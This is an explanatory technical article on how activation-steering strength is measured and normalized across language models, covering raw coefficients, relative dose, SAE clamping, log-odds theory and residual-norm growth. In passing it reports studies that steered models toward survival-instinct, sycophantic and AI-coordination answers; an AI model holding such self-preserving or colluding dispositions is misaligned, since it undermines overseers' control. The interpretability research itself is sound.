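# Units and normalization of activation steering strength across language models

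## What a steering strength measures

Activation steering changes how a language model behaves without changing its weights. A researcher finds a direction in the model's internal activations that is associated with a concept or behavior, such as cheerfulness, flattery or refusing a request, and adds a vector in that direction while the model generates text. The effect ends when the researcher stops adding the vector.

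Anyone steering a model has to choose how strongly to steer it. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) describes how the intended behavior never appears when the strength is too low, and how the model's performance collapses when it is too high. Steering papers therefore usually report a strength, but the values vary widely. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) tests coefficients from −2 to 2, while *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) goes up to 1,000 on one model and only 10 on another. Much of this variation comes from differences in units, so comparing the raw numbers is a poor way to tell which experiment steered its model more strongly.

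### The residual stream and the push

Most of today's language models are transformers, which break text into tokens (words or parts of words) and turn each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of blocks. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, one of the models in Raj's study, has 32 blocks and vectors with 4,096 entries. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes a block as an attention layer followed by an MLP layer. The attention layer carries information from one token position to another, and the MLP, a small neural network, works on each position separately. Each layer computes something from the vector it receives and adds the result back in, so at any depth the vector equals the token's original vector (its embedding) plus everything the earlier layers have added. Elhage and colleagues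 call this running sum the residual stream. People who write about steering mostly use "layer" for a whole block, so "steering at layer 15" usually means changing the residual stream where it leaves block 15.

The residual norm, r, is the Euclidean length, or L2 norm, of the residual-stream vector at a given layer. It equals the square root of the sum of the vector's squared entries. It can refer to the norm for a single token or to an average over many tokens.

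A steering vector, v, is the direction that the researcher adds. A common recipe for it is the difference of means. Taimeskhanov and colleagues, for instance, collect 500 responses that show a concept such as joy and another 500 that show its opposite or nothing in particular. They run both sets through the model they want to steer, record the residual stream at one layer, and subtract the second average from the first. Steering is then a single addition:

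h′ = h + αv

Here h is the residual stream at one token, h′ is the same vector after steering, and α is the coefficient that researchers usually report. A negative α steers the model away from the concept. Some researchers add the steering vector at every token position and others only at the last one.

Steering adds a vector to the residual stream whose length is |α| times the length of v. This length is the injected norm, so it depends on the length of v as well as on α. Suppose two teams both use α = 2, but the first team's vector has length 4 and the second team's has length 40. The first team adds a vector of length 8, and the second adds one of length 80. If the first team had rescaled its vector to length 1, it would have needed α = 8 for the same effect. The length of a difference-of-means vector depends on the examples used to compute it, and Raj notes that this length varies across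 behaviors and layers.

Scaling every steering vector to length 1 removes this ambiguity, because the coefficient's absolute value then equals the injected norm. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen scale their vectors this way, but the equality holds only when they steer with one vector at a time. When they steer Qwen3-1.7B along three directions at once, the three unit vectors add up to a vector of length 1.91, so a coefficient of −500 adds a vector with a norm of about 955.

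Steering vectors also come from sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a separate network trained to reconstruct each of a model's activations as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a very large set. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, and on average fewer than 300 features were active on any one token. The encoder gives each feature a number, the feature activation. The decoder multiplies each feature's vector by that number, then adds the results and a constant. The length of a feature's decoder vector, its decoder norm, is how far one unit of feature activation moves the reconstruction. Doubling the vector and halving the feature activation leaves the sum unchanged, so how far a feature activation of 5 moves the reconstruction depends on the decoder norm.

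### Why the size of the existing activation matters

A steering vector of length 8 is large relative to an activation of length 20 but tiny relative to one of length 1,500. This relative size matters because a transformer's attention and MLP layers never read the residual stream at its actual length. In the standard design that Taimeskhanov and colleagues describe, a normalization step comes before every attention layer, every MLP layer and the model's final output.

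A widespread form of this step is RMS normalization, which Zhang and Sennrich (2019) introduced in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*. It takes the root mean square of the vector's d entries,

RMS(h) = √((h₁² + … + h_d²) / d),

divides every entry by it, and multiplies each result by a gain that the model learned in training. Multiplying h by a positive constant k multiplies RMS(h) by k as well, as Zhang and Sennrich point out, and the two cancel. The vector (3, 4) has a root mean square of about 3.54 and becomes (0.85, 1.13) before the gains. The vector (30, 40) becomes exactly the same thing. The older LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean of the entries, shares the property.

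Now put a steering vector into this. Take an activation h with norm r and a push of length a along v. If the activation and the push both grow tenfold, the next layer reads the same numbers as before. With the two directions given, then, only the ratio a/r makes a difference to what that layer reads. This ratio is the relative dose, η:

η = |α| · ‖v‖ / r

where ‖v‖ is the length of v. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove what happens at the far end of the scale. As α grows without limit, h contributes less and less to the normalized sum, and the model's output settles on a distribution that depends on v and no longer on the prompt.

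This makes relative dose a natural first guess at a common unit, but it is only a guess, because each layer reads a normalized copy of the residual stream and adds its output to the unnormalized stream. If the stream were scaled up tenfold halfway through the model, the next layer would read the same input and produce the same output, but that output would be a tenth as large relative to the stream. The cancellation is therefore exact for a single reading but not for the whole run of the model. The online post *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass* reports that the residual norm in GPT2-XL, an older OpenAI model, grows by about 4.5% per layer. Its favored explanation, which builds on this mechanism, is that perhaps later layers can outweigh earlier content more easily than they can cancel it. Because of this growth, a push of fixed length is smaller relative to the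 stream when it is applied at a later layer.

Length also leaves out direction, which may be the more serious omission. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen compared steering interventions on Qwen3-1.7B that distorted the residual stream equally, with the same change in its length and the same angle between the old and new activations. Steering against three SAE features together turned 7 of 72 completions into text full of placeholders. Random directions with the same distortion did so in 6 of 2,400. A layer evidently responds far more to some directions than to others, and a ratio of lengths doesn't measure this difference.

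### Six ways of stating a strength

Papers use units of steering strength that hold different quantities fixed across tokens, layers and models. In a hypothetical example, the residual stream has norm 20, the steering vector has length 4, and α = 2.

| Unit | What it holds fixed | In the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Raw coefficient (α) | The multiplier of one particular vector | 2 |
| Injected norm | The length of the added vector | 8 |
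| Relative dose (η) | The added length as a share of the residual norm | 0.4 |
| Multiple of a feature's maximum activation | The amount of one SAE feature, relative to the highest amount on record | Needs an SAE feature, its decoder norm and its maximum |
| Angle | The direction of the activation after steering, relative to v | Needs the angle before steering |
| Matched effect | The size of a chosen change in the model's output | Needs the model itself and a set of prompts |

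The raw coefficient is less arbitrary when v is a difference of means at its original length, because α = 1 then moves an activation by exactly the average gap between the two sets of examples. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a study that steers a model for images and text with emotional directions such as fear, rejects the residual norm as a yardstick for this reason. The residual norms at the relevant layers were about 244 to 391 and the differences of means were 33 to 59 long, so a push of one full residual norm would have been about seven times as long as the difference of means. This is a good argument against η = 1 as a default, but a weaker one against relative dose as a unit, since η of about 0.14 would have given the push that the study wanted. However, η does not show how large a natural difference in the concept is in that model.

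Relative dose can also be defined in two ways. Raj divides by the average residual norm at the layer, so every token receives the same push, but that push is a different share of each token's own norm. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, scale the push to each token's own norm. In the invented case, a token with norm 40 would receive a push of 8 under the first rule and 16 under the second, and both could correctly be reported as 0.4.

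Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, measure the angle by the cosine between an activation and the steering direction, which they call the concept score. It is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular, and the researcher can choose a target value, γ, for the steered activation. In the invented case, the cosine after steering depends on the initial direction of h. If h was perpendicular to v, the push of 8 raises the cosine to about 0.37 and lengthens the activation from 20 to 21.5. If h pointed partly away from v, with a cosine of −0.4, the same push raises the cosine only to 0 and shortens the activation to 18.3. The same coefficient therefore changes both the angle and the length by amounts that depend on the token. Aparin and Gaintseva argue from this that steering needs two numbers, one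 for the angle and one for the norm.

Matching by effect compares steering strengths by how much they change the model's output, without using geometry. The usual measure is KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) compares the model's next-token probabilities with and without steering at a grid of strengths on a fixed set of texts, then interpolates to find the strength that yields a target KL. Each steering method then runs at its own coefficient but disturbs the output by the same amount. Raj uses a version of this for control experiments, matching other directions to the steering vector by off-target KL, which measures how much steering changes the output on prompts unrelated to the behavior. Taimeshkhanov and colleagues suggest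 choosing α in a similar way, by limiting how much the model's general next-token prediction may worsen and looking for the strongest expression of the concept within that limit. None of these measures can be calculated from the numbers 20, 4 and 2, because they depend on everything the model does after steering is applied.

### Adding and clamping

A steering strength given as a multiple of a feature's maximum activation can describe different operations. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark of steering methods, multiplies a steering factor by a maximum activation and uses the product as α in the ordinary addition. Templeton and colleagues instead use a method they call clamping. They split the residual stream into the part that the SAE reconstructs and the part that it misses, set one feature's activation in the reconstruction to a chosen value regardless of its previous value, and add the missed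 part back unchanged. In their best-known example, they set a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge to ten times its maximum.

Written as an addition, clamping a feature to the value s amounts to

h′ = h + (s − f)d

where f is the feature's activation at that token and d is its decoder vector. The push depends on what was already there. Suppose a feature has a decoder norm of 1 and a maximum activation of 5, and the researcher picks a strength of twice the maximum. Adding pushes every token by 10. Clamping pushes a token where the feature was silent by 10, and a token where it already stood at 4 by only 6. At a strength of zero the two operations part completely, since adding zero does nothing and clamping to zero removes the feature wherever it was active. "Twice the maximum" is thus an incomplete description until the researcher has named the operation, and also the texts that the maximum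 comes from, because a larger collection may well contain a higher one.

### Repeating an experiment and comparing two models

Researchers obtain a steering result at a particular layer and strength, its operating point. Readers need different information about it depending on their purpose. For a reader who wants to reproduce the result on the same model, α = 2 is sufficient if the paper also provides the vector at its original length, the layer, the token positions and the operation. This reader does not need the residual norm. A relative dose of 0.4 would be less useful to them if the paper did not specify which tokens were used to average the residual norm.

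Readers cannot use a raw coefficient such as α = 2 to tell which of two models is easier to steer, even if they have the steering vectors. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) write in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* that a raw coefficient "is not a comparable unit of intervention". They scale each vector to length 1 and inject a set fraction of the residual norm, which they argue restores comparability across model sizes. This equalizes the size of the push relative to the residual stream. But the effect also depends heavily on direction, so experiments are needed to test whether equal fractions are equal interventions. The same is true of equal angles and equal KL.

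Any one of these numbers can be enough for a second team to repeat an experiment but not enough for comparing two models, or the reverse.

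## Contrastive activation addition: coefficients in raw units

The simplest way to report a steering strength is to give the multiplier α and leave the vector unnormalized. Two papers from 2023 set this pattern, although one departed from it in a way that is easy to miss.

### Vectors from a single pair of prompts

In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) built each steering vector from one pair of prompts. To make a model's text more loving, they ran the words "Love" and "Hate" through it, recorded the residual stream at a chosen layer, and subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations. They multiplied this difference by an "injection coefficient" and added it to the residual stream of the user's prompt, starting at the first token. The contrasting prompts are short, so the method changes only the first few token positions.

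The successful examples on GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion parameters) use coefficients from 1 to 15. The "Anger" minus "Calm" vector, added at layer 20 with a coefficient of 10, made the model complete "I think you're" with abuse. A vector from the prompt "Bush did 9/11 because", added at layer 23 with a coefficient of 1, produced conspiracy theories about Barack Obama. A wedding vector with a coefficient of 100 produced garbled text about weddings. The team usually searched between 3 and 20 for a value that worked.

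They also measured the size of the anger vector. At a coefficient of 10, it was nearly ten times as long as the activations it was added to, a relative dose of almost 10. They estimate that about 90% of the next layer's input then came from the steering vector and the rest from the user's prompt. Surprisingly, the text stayed fluent at this dose. One likely reason is that the method leaves most positions unchanged, since changing the last position of the prompt reliably broke the model's syntax.

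Turner and colleagues then reused the same layers and coefficients on Llama-13B. The praise vector still worked, but the anger vector failed, as did one meant to make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome and one meant to stop it from talking about people getting hurt. Nobody can tell from the coefficients alone whether the failed vectors had the wrong direction for the new model or were added at the wrong strength. Turner and colleagues raise a similar doubt about their failures on GPT-2-XL, where some vectors may have needed much lower coefficients than others.

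### Hundreds of pairs and a common length

*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) describes a method, CAA, that uses hundreds of prompt pairs instead of one. Later papers often cite it as Rimsky et al., after the first author's earlier name. Each pair comes from a multiple-choice question in which one answer shows a behavior, such as sycophancy or a wish to survive, and the other shows its opposite. The researchers append each answer's letter to the question, record the residual stream at that letter, and take the difference between the two recordings. The steering vector is the average of these differences over 290 to 1,000 questions. They add it at every token position after the user's prompt.

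"Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition" steers the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 Chat toward and away from seven behaviors. It uses multipliers of −1 and 1 for choosing the layer, for the multiple-choice tests and for a check on general knowledge, and −2 and 2 for its examples of free text. GPT-4 and human readers both judged the text to be worse at larger multipliers, which the paper attributes partly to steering at every token position.

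Panickssery and colleagues' seven vectors differed in length, and they rescaled them to a common length across behaviors before multiplying, so these multipliers are not quite in raw units. At a given layer, a multiplier of 1 adds a vector of the same length for sycophancy as for refusal, but that vector does not generally equal the average difference between the two sets of examples for either behavior. Anyone who recomputes the vectors from the same questions without rescaling them will add a different vector at a multiplier of 1.

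On the 13-billion-parameter model at layer 13, a multiplier of 1 raised the average probability of the answer that showed a survival instinct from 0.35 to 0.63, but slightly lowered the probability of the sycophantic answer, from 0.63 to 0.60. Because the two steering vectors had been rescaled to equal length, a difference in strength can't explain this gap, so it must come from their directions or from the questions.

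The team did not equalize vector lengths across layers because it wanted to keep the "natural norm" of the activations at each layer. It then searched for the best layer using the same multiplier throughout. The team acknowledges that this could have favored some layers, since each may have its own best strength.

### What α = 1 means for a difference of means

The best argument for a raw coefficient is that α = 1 corresponds to the average gap between the two sets of examples, as long as the vector keeps its original length. If μ₊ is the average activation on examples that show the behavior and μ₋ is the average on examples that show the opposite, α = 1 moves μ₋ exactly to μ₊. A coefficient of 0.5 moves it half that distance, and 2 moves it twice as far.

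Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), plots activations along the line through the two averages, with the negative average μ₋ at −1 and the positive average μ₊ at 1. For behaviors that steer well, the activations on Llama 2 7B Chat cluster tightly around these two points, so adding the full difference between the averages moves most of the negative cluster to where the positive cluster was. For behaviors that steer badly, the clusters are wide and overlap. The same addition still moves μ₋ to μ₊, but many individual activations were not near their average before steering.

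*Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) criticizes this kind of addition for ignoring how much of the behavior is already present. On Braun's scale, steering with α = 1 moves an activation at −1 to 1 and an activation at 1 to 3. The two remain two units apart, which is why the paper calls such steering "non-standardized". CAA also measures its average gap at an answer letter and then applies it to ordinary prose, where the averages may well be different. The gap therefore describes the examples and is a less reliable guide to what happens at any other token.

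### A theory in which α multiplies log-odds

Taimeskhanov and colleagues offer a second meaning for α, in terms of probabilities instead of distances. They study a very simple language model that turns each context into a vector h and multiplies it by a matrix W to get a score, or logit, for every token. A softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. Steering changes Wh to Wh + αWv. Since v is a difference of averages, Wv is the average logits on the positive contexts minus the average logits on the negative ones. If the model has learned its training data perfectly, each logit is the logarithm of the token's true probability plus a constant that the softmax ignores. The push on token z is therefore α times

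M(z) = average of log p(z) over positive contexts − average of log p(z) over negative contexts

and the steered probability is

p_α(z) = p(z) · exp(αM(z)) / Σ p(z′) · exp(αM(z′))

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The paper calls M(z) the token's log-odds. If "happy" is typically four times as likely in joyful contexts as in the others, α = 1 multiplies its weight by 4, α = 2 multiplies it by 16, and α = −1 divides it by 4.

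In a made-up example, the vocabulary has only three words. The word "the" is equally likely in both sets (M = 0), "glad" is about 2.7 times as likely in the joyful set as in the other set (M = 1), and "joyful" is about 7.4 times as likely (M = 2). Before steering, their probabilities are 90%, 9% and 1%.

| α | "the" | "glad" | "joyful" | "glad" or "joyful" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 9.0% | 1.0% | 10.0% |
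| 1 | 73.9% | 20.1% | 6.1% | 26.1% |
| 2 | 42.6% | 31.5% | 25.9% | 57.4% |
| 3 | 13.3% | 26.8% | 59.8% | 86.7% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 5.7% | 93.9% | 99.6% |

The probability of "glad" rises to a peak of about 32% near α = 2.25, then falls. A token's probability rises as long as its M is above the probability-weighted average M, which increases with α. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that every token's probability rises and then falls in this way, except that tokens with the highest M always gain probability and those with the lowest always lose it. Tokens outside the target concept peak at lower strengths than tokens inside it. This suggests a useful range of α in which the concept is already prominent but probability isn't yet concentrated on a few words. The peak also depends on the context, so no single α is best for every prompt.

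The last column shows the result for a whole concept, whose probability follows a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. Equal steps in α therefore change the probability by different amounts. When two concepts are compared at α = 1, one may be on the flat lower part of its curve while the other is on the steep part.

Under the theory, steering also increases cross-entropy, the usual measure of how badly a model predicts text. Near α = 0, the increase is proportional to α² and to the variance of M. If v doubles in length and keeps its direction, M doubles for every token, so the same small α increases cross-entropy about four times as much.

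At very large α, the simple model puts all its probability on the tokens with the highest M. Normalization prevents this in a real transformer, so the output converges to a distribution that depends only on the steering vector, and cross-entropy levels off.

### Assumptions and tests on eleven models

The proofs about tokens and concepts assume a much simpler setting than real language models. The vocabulary splits into concepts that don't overlap, and each context contains tokens of only one concept. A token has one fixed probability after any context of its own concept and a lower fixed probability after any other context. A single matrix maps the steered vector to the output, with no later layers or normalization. Taimeskhanov and colleagues admit that the assumption about concepts is unrealistic, and they tested how much of their results holds in real models.

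The experiments steered eleven models toward twelve concepts, among them joy, evil and math. The models ranged from a one-layer GPT with 9 million parameters to Qwen3 8B, and included versions of GPT-2, Gemma 3, Llama 2 and Mistral. In middle and late layers, the probability of most tracked tokens rose and then fell as α increased, while that of a few kept rising. The tracked tokens were chosen from the most likely ones at α = 200, so they are words that strong steering favors, not a random sample of the vocabulary. For a version with vectors scaled to length 1, the tokens were chosen at α = 2,000.

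To estimate how often a concept appeared, they sampled 32 completions for each of 12 prompts at every strength and had another model, Gemma 3 12B, judge them. The curves were mostly sigmoid, though they call the prediction only partially verified in the appendix, and results were more erratic at early layers. The judge caused some of these problems. When they steered Gemma 3 1B toward evil, it counted words such as "cold" and "sad" as evil, and stricter instructions removed much of the false early rise. The judge also accepted any word linked to the concept, even in nonsense, so a high point on these curves doesn't show that the text was usable.

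Cross-entropy gave the closest match. On a million tokens of web text, it rose as α moved away from 0 in either direction and levelled off at large strengths in all the models.

In the theory, the tokens with the highest M should dominate under strong steering. In real models, this held at the final layer but generally not at intermediate layers, where most researchers steer. The broad shape of the response to α therefore seems to carry over to real models, but in the middle layers α can't be read as an exact exponent on each word's odds.

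### Why disagreement shortens the vector

Even at its original length, a CAA vector is shorter than the average length of the differences that went into it, because differences that point in different directions partly cancel when averaged. A short calculation gives the amount of cancellation.

Take n differences d₁, …, dₙ, each of length D, and let ρ be the average cosine between two different ones. Their average is v = (d₁ + … + dₙ)/n. Squaring its length gives n terms in which a difference meets itself, each equal to D², and n(n − 1) terms in which it meets another, each equal to ρD² on average:

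‖v‖² = [nD² + n(n − 1)ρD²] / n² = D² · [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

With many examples the last fraction vanishes, and

‖v‖ ≈ D√ρ

The vector is half as long as a typical difference if ρ = 0.25 and 0.9 times as long if ρ = 0.81. Suppose two behaviors have these values of ρ, and D = 10 for both. At α = 1, steering adds a vector of length 5 for the first and 9 for the second. To add a vector of length 10, a researcher would need α = 2 for the first and about 1.11 for the second.

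With a single pair, n = 1 and the vector keeps its full length D for any ρ, so this shortening did not affect the vectors of Turner and colleagues. For a behavior with ρ = 0.25, moving from one pair to several hundred halves the push even though the reported strength α stays the same.

Braun measured the effect on Llama 2 7B Chat at layer 13, with 500 pairs for each of 36 behaviors. The individual differences were broadly similar in length across behaviors, though somewhat longer for those that steered well. The steering vectors varied far more in length. The individual differences were on average about twice as long as the steering vector for the most steerable behaviors, and more than four times as long for the least steerable. By the formula above, these ratios correspond to a ρ of about 0.25 and less than about 0.06, respectively. At the same α, steering therefore added a vector more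 than twice as long for the most steerable behaviors as for the least steerable ones.

This complicates the thesis's main finding that agreement between the differences predicts how well a behavior can be steered. Braun measures agreement by the average cosine between each difference and the finished vector v. When all the differences have length D, this average is exactly ‖v‖/D, the vector's length in units of D, which is about √ρ. The steerability score is the slope of the model's preference for the matching answer against the multiplier, with vectors at their original length. A shorter vector would get a lower slope even if the model responded equally strongly to each unit of added length. Some of the correlation may therefore come from leaving the vectors unnormalized.

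Short vectors are unlikely to fully explain the poor steering. On the six least steerable behaviors, steering moved around half of the test questions away from the intended answer, compared with between 9.5% and 22.5% on the six most steerable. Lengthening a vector that moves an answer the wrong way would mostly move it further that way. Poor agreement seems to go with both a short vector and, as Braun argues, a poor direction.

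Cancellation is not always a defect. Panickssery and colleagues found that activations at the answer position always separate by letter, A from B, whatever the behavior. For example, each difference might contain the same behavior component of length 5 and a perpendicular letter component of length 8.66, for a total length of 10. The letter component points one way when A is the matching answer and the opposite way when B is. If the letters are balanced, averaging cancels only the letter component, so the vector has length 5 and ρ is 0.25. A short vector can therefore be the right size for the average gap, which is a reason to keep its length, but a reader who sees only α = 1 cannot tell how short it is.

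### Where the raw coefficient stops being useful

A raw coefficient works well for repeating a study when the researchers publish the steering vector. If they publish only the examples, a second team has to rebuild the vector, and the result can depend on how the prompts are worded. Braun found that adding instructions or worked examples to the training prompts made the activation differences agree more closely, which also makes their mean, the steering vector, longer relative to the individual differences. Vectors for the same behavior built from different prompt styles had cos
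ine similarities as low as 0.07, so α = 1 could add a vector of a different length in a nearly orthogonal direction.

Researchers comparing behaviors or datasets can keep the steering vectors at their original lengths or rescale them to a common length. At the original lengths, α = 1 adds each behavior's own average gap, so the size of the push varies between behaviors. Rescaling makes the pushes equal in size for a given α, but α = 1 no longer corresponds to any behavior's gap. Either choice is defensible, but the same α means different things under each. Panickssery and colleagues chose a common length, and Raj also rescales vectors of this kind.

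Giving the steering vectors for all behaviors the same length isn't enough to make multipliers comparable between models. At layer 13 and a multiplier of 1, Panickssery and colleagues raised the probability of answers that favored coordination with other AIs from 0.30 to 0.75 on the smaller Llama 2 model, but only from 0.22 to 0.39 on the larger one. The larger model may be more resistant to steering, or the steering may have been weaker relative to its activations. Telling these apart requires knowing how long the activations were in each model. The models also have different steering vectors and residual streams, and layer 13 was the best layer for the smaller model but usually not for the larger. Claims about trends with model size, such as one about the Qwen3 family, have the same problem.

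## How activation size varies by model, layer and token

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered Qwen3-1.7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B-it at layer 20 and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at layer 19. For each model, they averaged the residual norm over every token position in six prompts, including positions in the chat template, the fixed text that marks where a user's message begins and ends. They then chose a range of coefficients roughly in line with that average, so their results show how well approximate scaling by activation size works.

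| Model | Mean residual norm | Largest coefficient for one feature | Relative dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Instruct | 1,577 | 1,000 | 0.63 |
| Gemma-2-2B-it | 772 | 400 | 0.52 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 35 | 10 | 0.29 |

The steering vectors have length 1, so the coefficient equals the injected norm. The coefficients differ across models by a factor of 100, but the relative doses differ by a factor of only 2.2. Choosing coefficients by eye therefore removed most of the difference between models, though matching Qwen's dose would have required coefficients of about 490 on Gemma and 22 on Llama.

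The remaining gap matters for one of their conclusions. They call Llama's response to steering the cleanest of the three because none of its 420 completions triggered their detector for word loops and very short text. But Llama also received the smallest relative dose. When they changed the coefficient from −10 to −17.9, a relative dose of 0.51, the detector flagged 12.5% of completions on ordinary tasks such as writing a recipe, up from none. Word variety fell from 0.80 to 0.27 of the unsteered level. A coefficient of +17.9 did much less damage, so the smaller dose is probably only part of the reason for Llama's clean result.

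### Most tokens are shorter than the average

A relative dose of 0.63 understates how hard the study pushed most of Qwen's tokens. If the push is at right angles to the activation, Pythagoras' theorem gives the change in length:

‖h′‖ / ‖h‖ = √(1 + η²)

In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any given activation. A push of 1,000 on an activation of norm 1,577 should therefore make it 1.18 times as long. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen measured an average length ratio of about 1.58 for random directions and 1.57 for their main feature. A ratio of 1.57 corresponds to a relative dose of 1.21 and an activation norm of about 830.

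They attribute the discrepancy to the generated tokens, whose norms averaged about 840. This can't be the full explanation, because they averaged both the factor of 1.57 and the norm of 1,577 over prompt tokens. Pushes of 500 and 1,500 lengthened the activations by factors of 1.17 and 2.07, which also imply a norm of about 825. The simplest explanation is that most prompt tokens have norms near 830 and a few with enormous norms raise the mean.

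A single token with a very large norm can nearly double a prompt's average norm. In a hypothetical prompt of 30 tokens, 29 have a norm of 830 and one has a norm of about 23,000, for an average of 1,577. Adding a steering vector of norm 1,000 multiplies the norm of each ordinary token by 1.57 and barely changes that of the largest, so the ratio of new to old norm, averaged over all 30 tokens, is 1.55.

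Llama shows the same pattern. Random pushes of length 17.9 made its activations 1.74 times as long on average, which implies a typical norm of about 13 instead of 35. For a typical prompt token, the largest single-feature coefficients therefore amounted to relative doses of about 1.2 on Qwen and 0.8 on Llama. Both doses are much higher than those in the table, and the gap between the models is smaller.

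### Why training does not fix the scale

Predicting text does not require a particular residual norm, such as 35 or 1,577. If someone multiplied a model's embeddings by ten, along with everything its attention and MLP layers add to the residual stream, normalization would cancel the factor of ten almost exactly, and the model would predict essentially the same next tokens. The small difference comes from a tiny constant that implementations add inside the normalization. A trained model's scale presumably depends on its initial weights, on how strongly training penalizes large weights, and on its architecture.

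Steering vectors also differ widely in length across model families. In *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages*, Laurent, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2026) computed steering vectors as the difference in mean activation between positive and negative words. The vectors reached lengths above 10,000 on Gemma-3-4B and about 1,150 on Qwen3-4B, but stayed below 25 on Llama-3.2-3B. The number of entries cannot explain this, since the Gemma and Qwen vectors have 2,560 entries and the Llama vectors have 3,072.

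These are lengths of steering vectors, not residual norms, but the two are related. If all of a model's activations were ten times as long, the difference between two mean activations would be ten times as long too. A difference of means that hasn't been rescaled therefore already reflects the model's activation scale. This helps explain how Laurent and colleagues could search the same coefficients, from 0.5 to 1, on all three models. They added only selected entries of each vector, which reduced the lengths to at most about 500, 50 and 2.5 for the three models in the same order.

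### Growth with depth

Within a single model, the residual norm usually rises from layer to layer. In *Angular Steering*, Vu and Nguyen (2025) plot this growth for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and describe it as exponential. They argue that this growth makes coefficients hard to tune, because a value that suits one layer doesn't suit another. Aparin and Gaintseva also found that norms increased with depth in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models.

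The basic cause is that every layer adds to the stream. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* illustrates this with a short calculation. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) assumes that each of L layers adds an independent random vector of length 1. Such vectors are at right angles on average, so their squared lengths add up:

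E‖h‖² = L

The norm is then about √L, or 5.7 after 32 layers. For whole transformer blocks, *Transformers Get Stable* (2024) similarly finds that the variance of the stream rises in proportion to the number of layers.

The norm of the residual stream grows faster if layer outputs point the same way as the existing stream. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) describes this case for early training, when layer outputs may point roughly along the original embedding. The norm can then grow in proportion to L instead of √L.

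Exponential growth requires later layers to write longer outputs. A layer needs an output about as long as the stream itself to overwrite what is already there. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* suggests that models lengthen their outputs mostly through the learned gains in their normalization steps, since training penalizes large weights. If each layer adds a vector at right angles to the stream, with a length that is a fixed share p of the current norm, each layer multiplies the norm by √(1 + p²). A share of 0.3 gives growth of 4.4% per layer, close to the 4.5% reported for GPT2-XL. Growth at this rate increases the norm roughly eightfold over that model's 48 blocks.

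In real models, the norm of the residual stream grows at different rates in different layers. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) measures the size of each layer's contribution relative to the size of the residual stream in Llama 3.1 70B. This relative size drops sharply near the middle of the model and stays low until the last few layers. A researcher who moves a steering vector to another layer therefore has to measure the norm there.

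### Gemma's extra normalization layers

Gemma 2 normalizes the input of each attention and MLP layer, as other models do, and also normalizes the output before adding it to the residual stream. This controls the length of each addition, but the stream can still grow as the additions accumulate. The length of their sum depends on the learned gains and on how closely the additions align in direction.

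*LayerRoPE* (2026) compares the two designs in models with 368 million and 1.3 billion parameters. The variance of the residual stream grew with depth in both designs, and grew more when the model also normalized layer outputs. The paper's modification, which lets blocks amplify what they write, increased the growth further. In the 1.3-billion-parameter models, it raised the final variance 4-fold under the standard design and 94-fold under the design with extra normalization. The norm scales roughly with the square root of the variance, so it rose about 2-fold and 9.7-fold, respectively. Differences in architecture alone can therefore give models of the same size very different residual norms.

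### First tokens and a few very large entries

The tokens with huge norms that seem to distort the Qwen average are probably at the start of the prompt. Aparin and Gaintseva found that the first prompt token can have a disproportionately large norm in Llama and Qwen models. They describe it as an attention sink, a token that receives a large share of the attention from later positions whatever its content.

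The coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, measures the spread of norms. The figures below are averages over ten collections of text, taken three quarters of the way through each model's layers.

| Model | All prompt tokens | Last prompt token | Generated tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 99.6% | 52.7% | 21.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (base model) | 126.1% | 8.8% | 89.6% |
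| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 140.0% | 8.0% | 12.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 220.6% | 7.7% | 13.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 478.8% | 7.2% | 11.0% |

The hypothetical prompt with one huge token activation has a coefficient of variation of about 255%, which is between the values for the two Qwen models. So a single outlier per prompt can produce a spread of this size.

First-token outliers may also have inflated the vector lengths that Laurent and colleagues report for Qwen and Llama. They ran words and short phrases through the models without surrounding text, so many of the tokens they averaged were at or near the start. If positive and negative entries differed in average token count, the subtraction would have left part of the outlier in the vector.

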